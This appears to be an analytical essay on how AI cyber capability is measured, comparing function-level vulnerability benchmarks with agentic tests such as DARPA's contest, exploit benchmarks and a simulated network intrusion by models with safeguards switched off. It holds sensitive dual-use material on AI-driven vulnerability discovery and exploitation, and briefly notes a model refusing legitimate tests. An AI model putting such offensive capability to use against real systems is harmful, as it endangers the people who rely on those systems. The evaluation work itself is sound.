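Google doesn't say in its post how many of the 1,072 bugs AI found. It credits language models with writing candidate fixes for most vulnerabilities, which would raise the number of fixes even if the number of discoveries stayed the same. Outsiders also reported far more bugs than usual, and by March Chrome's security team had received more reports than in all of 2025. Many of those people were probably using AI too, so AI may well have had a part in most of the 1,072. But the harness could have found anywhere from a modest minority of them to nearly all.

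The harness works on source code alone and can run different models over the code several times. It gives them a knowledge base of Chrome's past CVEs and full code history. Developers write files that explain which inputs each component trusts, and a separate critic agent uses these files to judge the findings. The files supply some of the context that Mythos Preview lacked when it overrated the Temporal flaw. If a report includes a proof of concept, Google then tries to reproduce the flaw on the affected operating systems and browser versions.

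The best example is a flaw that was in Chrome for more than 13 years. An attacker who had already taken over the process that displays a web page could use it to trick the rest of the browser into reading local files. Google reports that the harness produces fewer false positives than before, but doesn't publish the rate or the cost. Google still relies on fuzzing, which it calls especially effective for bugs that involve distant parts of the code or unlikely combinations of operations.

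### A contest with planted bugs

None of these records compares an agent with a fuzzer on the same bugs. The AI Cyber Challenge, the DARPA contest in which Theori came third, allows that comparison because the organisers planted the bugs and knew how many there were. In the final, seven teams' systems worked on real open-source C and Java programs for about 143 hours without human help. They had to find bugs, prove them with a crashing input and write patches. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the results using the organisers' data and the teams' code.

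DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven teams' systems together found 54 of 63 planted bugs, or 86 percent, and patched 43. Each team found fewer than 54 on its own. The slides shown at the event, DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, gave the number of planted bugs as 70, which DARPA later corrected to 63.

The systems also found bugs that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, 12 of them patched.

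Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on many processors at once to see how many of the planted bugs older methods could find. It found 34 of the 63. The teams' systems found 22 that it missed. The following table combines these figures with DARPA's total.

| Planted bugs | The fuzzer found | The fuzzer missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one team found | 32 | 22 | 54 |
| No team found | 2 | 7 | 9 |
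| Total | 34 | 29 | 63 |

A fuzzer alone can find 32 of the 54 bugs the AI systems found, so the other 22 are much better evidence of what language models add. Zhang and colleagues attribute those 22 mainly to the models, since nearly all the teams also ran fuzzers in parallel and few had improved their fuzzers in other ways. Some required an input in a complicated format, such as a PDF with an embedded form. Others were behind a check that random changes to the input almost never pass, such as one for compressed data or for text that matches a pattern. The models' advantage was larger in Java, where the fuzzer found only 4 of 23 bugs, than in C, where it found 30 of 40.

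The comparison isn't entirely fair to either side. Zhang and colleagues ran the fuzzer only on the fuzz drivers that could reach a planted bug, while the teams had to search up to 55 drivers per project. The organisers had also deliberately made many of the C bugs easy for a fuzzer to find, because they wanted to test patching. Several systems broke down, and those of Theori and second-placed Trail of Bits stopped working partway through, so the final partly measured reliability.

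The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. DARPA's often-quoted $152 is the cost of one successful task, which could be a crashing input, a patch, a verdict on a bug alert or a report that linked them. Several teams could each succeed at several tasks on the same bug. Dividing the total by the 54 planted and 18 real bugs gives about $5,000 per distinct bug, including patches. The fuzzer used 8,906 CPU-hours, which would cost roughly $450 at a typical cloud price of 5 cents an hour. Fuzzing was probably far cheaper for the bugs it could find, even allowing for its head start.

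The contest also included a small test of whether the systems could recognise genuine bug alerts. The organisers sent out 13 alerts, eight of them genuine. Two teams that relied mainly on a language model's assessment got 10 and 9 right, while accepting every alert would have got 8 right. Two other teams accepted only alerts that they could match to a crash. They made no mistakes, but one of them answered for only one alert. Team Atlanta, which won the contest, also used crashes but matched them to two false alerts.

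Planted bugs are an imperfect stand-in for real ones. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, basing them on past vulnerabilities, and in about half the cases they told the systems which recent change to examine. Of the 22 bugs that only the AI systems found, 15 came with this hint. People similarly chose the commits that Big Sleep examined. The 86 percent therefore can't serve as an estimate of how many unknown bugs an agent would find in OpenSSL or Chrome. The models of 2026 are also much stronger than those in the contest.

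After the final, DARPA offered the teams prize money to use their systems on important open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects by March 2026. Nobody had planted these vulnerabilities, so there is no known total to compare them with.

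## Do function-level scores mislead assessments of AI cyber capability?

### From functions to claims about AI

Google's dangerous-capability tests for its first Gemini models, announced in 2023, included finding vulnerabilities in functions' source code. The models' accuracy was low. Google also gave them a command line and a set of hacking exercises. The strongest models solved entry-level exercises, but all of them struggled with longer exploration and planning. About a year later, Big Sleep found the SQLite bug with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The earlier models' low accuracy would therefore have been a bad guide to what the next generation could do as an agent. Big Sleep used a newer model in a purpose-built harness, though, so the find doesn't prove that Google had misjudged the earlier models.

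In May 2026, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues drew a much broader conclusion from a function-level test. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* calls general-purpose models "structurally unprepared for cybersecurity" and argues that the field needs specialised ones. The researchers work at SuperIntel, a start-up that trains specialised security models, and the study included two of its models.

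The test had 150 functions in C, Java and Python, 78 of them vulnerable and 72 benign. Each model had to say whether a function was vulnerable and name the type of flaw. A correct "vulnerable" verdict counted only if the type matched exactly, so a model that confused two closely related authorisation flaws got no credit.

| Model | Vulnerable functions caught, of 78 | False alarms, of 72 | Gap between the two rates |
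|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 66 (85%) | 7 (10%) | 75 points |
| Codex 5.3 | 64 (82%) | 11 (15%) | 67 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 (90%) | 20 (28%) | 62 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 (91%) | 26 (36%) | 55 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 (92%) | 31 (43%) | 49 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 (90%) | 33 (46%) | 44 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 (74%) | 24 (33%) | 41 points |

Dahiya and colleagues emphasise the false alarm rates of 15 to 46 percent, which they say would make the general-purpose models impractical for routine use. The same models look better in the last column, where all six have gaps above 40 points. A model that ignored the code would have a gap of zero. The best net score on function-only pair tests in Cichoń and Dmitruk's study was about 22 points. The choice of functions probably accounts for much of that difference, so neither result is strong evidence about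 models' ability in general.

SuperIntel's own model classified 131 of the 150 functions correctly, and Codex 5.3 got 125 right. A lead of six functions could easily be luck. GPT-5.4 came last, but it was the only general-purpose model that ran without reasoning.

The paper also tested agents on five web applications with 118 known flaws. The agents could send requests to the applications but could not see their source code. The main comparison used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in four set-ups.

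| Claude Code's set-up | Flaws found, of 118 |
|---|---|
| A direct request to test the application | 17 (14%) |
| The same, with browser and web-security tools | 36 (31%) |
| Those tools and a set testing procedure for each type of flaw | 83 (70%) |
| Set procedures, with ordinary software confirming each flaw | 68 (58%) |

The abstract gives the coverage in the first two set-ups as 4–8 percent and 10–19 percent, which doesn't match these totals from the paper's results. The third row is a bigger problem for the paper's conclusion, because a general-purpose agent found 83 of the flaws once it had a harness that told it how to test for them. This supports the paper's claim that method matters more than scale, but it is evidence for a better harness rather than a specialised model. The company designed both the applications and the procedures, so the harness might do less well on someone else's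 software.

GPT-5.4 also refused to continue in two or three of every five legitimate tests, and Dahiya and colleagues left it out of the complete runs with set procedures. Refusals matter to a customer, but they result from the developer's safeguards and are weak evidence of what the model could do without them.

### Choosing a model to review code

Function-level scores are most useful to someone who wants a model to read code and report flaws without a harness. A person then has to check every report, so false alarms on patched code waste that person's time. For example, the model might report an overflow that a maintainer has just fixed by adding the missing length check.

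Pair tests predict this kind of false alarm fairly well. The models in AISLE's single-call test often raised it on the repaired FreeBSD function. Access to the repository doesn't necessarily prevent it, since Opus 5.5 flagged many patched PrimeVul functions even with that access.

Function-level tests are worth keeping for other reasons too. They measure the model without its harness, which is useful to anyone who plans to build a different harness or use none. They also don't require anyone to build or run the program, so they can include flaws that don't cause a crash, such as missing permission checks.

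A balanced test makes false alarms look less serious than they are. If the models kept their rates from the SuperIntel test on PrimeVul's full test set, where vulnerable functions are rare, Sonnet 4.6 would raise about 17 false alarms for each vulnerable function it caught, Codex 5.3 about 7, and SuperIntel's model about 4. Most real programs probably have an even smaller share of vulnerable functions. The lower false alarm rate of SuperIntel's model could therefore be a real advantage for a reviewer, if it held up in a test with more than 72 benign functions.

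A buyer also needs to know how often a model flags ordinary code. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) measured this for Intern-Decision-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, using AUC. Here, AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen vulnerable function higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would give 0.50. The AUC was 0.73 against benign functions but only 0.56 against patched ones. In 71 C and C++ pairs, the vulnerable version scored higher 30 times, lower 25 times and the same 16 times.

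At one cutoff, the model flagged 15 percent of vulnerable functions and 6 percent of benign ones. It would be far too unreliable as a reviewer on its own, but it flagged vulnerable functions 2.5 times as often as benign ones, so it could help an agent decide where to look first. Someone who saw only the pair results might have rejected the model, yet the paper reports that small models like this one, working in a harness, find memory-safety flaws at scale on ordinary graphics cards.

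The best measure also depends on who is using the model. *Seclens* (2026) scores models separately for different roles, using measures such as recall, cost per correctly detected vulnerability and the range of severities covered. A volunteer with an hour a week needs a model that raises few false alarms, while a company checking its own payment system might accept hundreds to avoid missing one serious flaw.

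### Ranking models

Pair scores are much less useful for deciding which model is better at security. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, had a higher pair-correct score than Claude Opus 4.8 on four of six sets and tied with it on another. On the JitVul pairs, Qwen3-8B got 23 percent right, Opus 4.8 got 12 percent, and GPT-5.2 got 9 percent.

The net score removes some of this oddity. By that score, Qwen3-8B beats Opus 4.8 on two sets, ties on one and loses on three. The two models still look closer than anyone who has used them for programming would expect.

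The model rankings from the six sets partly agree, so they aren't just noise. Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings, from 0 for none to 1 for identical orders. For pair-correct it was 0.65, while random rankings would exceed 0.33 only one time in twenty. Some of the agreement comes from shared data, since the pooled set includes PrimeVul pairs. Stable habits, such as flagging nearly everything, would also produce agreement without showing which model understands code best. Only three of the 36 comparisons between neighbouring models in the rankings showed a difference larger than chance would explain.

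Tests that require a working result can separate models much more clearly. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can write inputs that trigger known flaws in browser engines and the Linux kernel. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 58 percent of 344 flaws, and the open model GLM-5 succeeded on 13, or less than 4 percent. Part of that gap may come from their harnesses, because GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex and GLM-5 in OpenCode. Cichoń and Dmitruk's study included neither model, so it is also unclear how far apart the two would have scored on a pair test.

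### Can a low score rule out a dangerous capability?

A low score on an easy test can indicate an upper limit on a model's ability if every harder task requires the same skill. For example, a model that couldn't read C would be unlikely to find flaws by reading C programs. But an agent doesn't have to judge a function in isolation, because it can read the callers or run the program. Opus 4.6 found hundreds of real vulnerabilities despite low PrimeVul scores, so a low function-level score doesn't imply that a model can't find them as an agent.

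This use of the scores is the most dangerous of the three, because governments and companies need to know when a model might help someone carry out a serious attack. OpenAI places a model at its Critical level if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended critical systems without human help
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from start to finish, given only a general goal

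Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. Poor performance at judging whether single functions are vulnerable would not have justified ruling it out.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, in every completed run and without human help. Just eight months earlier, in April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's attack on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy had stronger defences and no deliberate way in.

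The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
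| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The institute had not previously seen models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools in its simulated networks, according to Constantin. It considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company.

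Zero Energy also tests intrusion rather than code review. An intruder may get further by finding an exposed password or an account with too many permissions than by reading source code. The result can't show how accurately the Astra models would judge PrimeVul functions, and neither model appears to have a published pair score. It does show that assessors need to test intrusion directly.

The contrast with older pair scores also reflects differences between models, not just between tasks. GPT-5.2, for example, is older than either Astra model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the network that the Astra models always broke into, so a large part of the recent change comes from differences between models.

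### Tests that require a working attack

Assessors now have several tests in which an agent must make something happen. In CyberGym, one of the best known, Lee and colleagues give the agent a description of a known flaw, and it has to write an input for a fuzz driver. The input is correct if it crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one. ZeroDayBench covers defence and, according to Dahiya and colleagues, tests whether agents can patch 22 vulnerabilities.

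Other tests require more than a crash. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on three of them: ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SCONE-bench. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives more recent scores for the first two. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes FrontierCyber, which the company used to evaluate the model with OpenAI.

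| Test | Task | How the test checks success | Recent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Trigger a known flaw in V8, Firefox's JavaScript engine or the Linux kernel | Runs the input on three builds, and a language model judges the evidence | GPT-5.5: 58% of 344 |
| ExploitBench | Exploit a known V8 flaw, with its patch as a guide | Automatic tests of 16 abilities an attacker could gain | GPT-6 Astra: 100% |
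| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into a way to run unauthorised code | The agent retrieves a secret string, and a model judges which flaw it used | GPT-6 Astra: 42.4% |
| SCONE-bench | Find a flaw in a program that holds cryptocurrency, and steal the money in a simulation | The simulated money stolen | Mythos Preview: all 12 flaws, worth $35 million |
| FrontierCyber | Reach a security goal on current software or hardware | A check specific to each goal | GPT-6 Astra: 86 of 226 |

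ExploitBench shows why a crash alone can be a poor measure of danger. Every model that Cheng and colleagues discuss could trigger the benchmark's 41 flaws, but only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress towards exploiting them inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain such bugs. Mythos Preview took full control of the V8 process with 21 of the flaws, and no other model did so in the same harness. The benchmark replays the harder exploits with randomised memory layouts so that an agent can't simply copy an address from an earlier run.

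ExploitGym found a similar gap. It gave agents the source code, a description of each flaw and an input that triggered it. With a two-hour limit and some defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15.

### Where these tests mislead

Even a working exploit can be hard to score. Lee and colleagues point out that CyberGym's crash rule can reject a correct answer. A strong agent may reach the same vulnerability by a route that the developers' patch didn't close, so its input still crashes the patched program. SEC-bench Pro therefore runs each input on the vulnerable, patched and latest versions, and uses a language model to judge whether the input triggered the intended flaw. Of the inputs the model accepted, 99.1 percent were valid, and it accepted 97.2 percent of all valid inputs.

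Models may also succeed in a way the test doesn't count. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview retrieved 226 secret strings, 69 of them through a flaw other than the intended one. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. Those 69 should count if the assessor wants to measure the ability to break in, but not if the aim is to measure skill with a particular flaw.

Most of these tests use public flaws, which a model may have seen in training. GPT-6 Astra's score on ExploitBench fell from 100 to 39.0 percent on a newer version with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze. Memory could explain some of that drop, but the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. Memory also doesn't explain everything models do on old flaws. For one V8 flaw from 2023, Mythos Preview built a reliable exploit with an approach that a benchmark author, Seunghyun Lee, had discussed privately and dismissed as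 too complex. Lee knew of no public information about the technique.

SCONE-bench avoids this problem by using only exploits that people reported after the models' training data ended, but that leaves just 12. Mythos Preview solved all 12 within eight attempts per contract, so the benchmark can't show how much better a later model is. The dollar total also depends on how much money a few contracts happened to hold.

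Once models reach the top scores on a test, those scores show only a minimum level of ability. ExploitBench was a useful measure of the leading models for only months. In Irregular's shorter tests of vulnerability research and exploitation, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 85 percent, leaving little room for higher scores.

Agents in most of these tests also know that a flaw exists, which makes the search easier. ExploitBench provides the patch, which reveals where the flaw is. An agent never has to conclude that the code is safe, so readers can learn almost nothing about false alarms from the scores. A pair test includes a repaired function to check for false alarms, which is one reason to keep pair tests alongside the newer ones.

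FrontierCyber comes closer to a real search because nobody plants a flaw or defines a route in advance. GPT-6 Astra found new vulnerabilities while attempting FrontierCyber's challenges. It could use one, in a widely used database system, to take over the server process. Another, in a phone, could let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. A third was in a browser's JavaScript engine, although Irregular had turned off the sandbox that would normally contain the attack.

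FrontierCyber has the disadvantage that nobody knows whether its unsolved challenges can be solved. Its difficulty ratings are also predictions, and some appear to be wrong. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 30 percent of the medium ones, but 39 percent of the hard ones. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenges in the highest category, which Irregular interprets as a failure to break into fully hardened targets.

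Time limits can also hide ability. Lee and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 often ran out of time on SEC-bench Pro but solved most of the tasks it finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in at Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so all 12 of its successful runs would have counted as failures under ExploitGym's two-hour limit. If an agent had too little time or a weak harness, its low score can therefore be as poor an upper bound on its ability as a low function-level score.

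### Repairing function-level tests

The easiest fix is to publish more of the results researchers already have. Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend reporting all four pair outcomes, the net score, the expected result for a model that flags at random, and a margin of error. They advise against publishing F1 or accuracy on its own. They also recommend ranking one model above another only when their difference on the same pairs is larger than chance would explain.

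Some researchers already do part of this. *AEGIS* (2026) reports the pair-correct rate minus the reversed rate under the name Vulnerability Prediction Score. It also reports the false positive rate, which shows when a model flags everything.

Researchers also need to agree on what counts as a verdict. Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend a fixed verdict line that a simple program can read, along with a count of how often a language model reading the full answer disagrees with it. The choice can greatly change an individual model's score. One modified version of GPT-OSS-20B wrote "vulnerable" for both functions in 99 percent of pairs. It got 0.6 percent of pairs right by its verdict lines, but 16 to 18 percent when other models judged its explanations. Using a model as the judge can also lower a score. One judge reduced GPT-5.2's pair-correct rate from 11.1 to 6.4 percent, mostly by reading "not vulnerable"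 answers as "vulnerable".

Better reporting can't supply the code missing from a benchmark, so Cichoń and Dmitruk call for pairs that a reader can judge from the function's text. A benchmark could also give credit for stating the condition that would make a function unsafe, as Liu and Böhme's method does. It could also include ordinary functions from the same programs to measure how often a model flags them as vulnerable, which pairs don't show.

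If the estimate by Li and colleagues holds for PrimeVul's 435 test pairs, keeping only the decidable pairs would leave about 120. For a model that gives the two functions different verdicts in a fifth of those pairs, the net score would have a margin of error of about 8 points, too wide to separate most of the leading models.

A set of 400 decidable pairs would roughly halve that margin, but its makers would have to examine about 1,400 functions to find them, which could take around 700 hours at the pace of Risse and colleagues' manual check. They would also have to decide which conventions a reader may rely on, such as which function should check for a null pointer, and state them in the prompt. If they applied a standard as strict as Risse and colleagues', they might find no decidable pairs.
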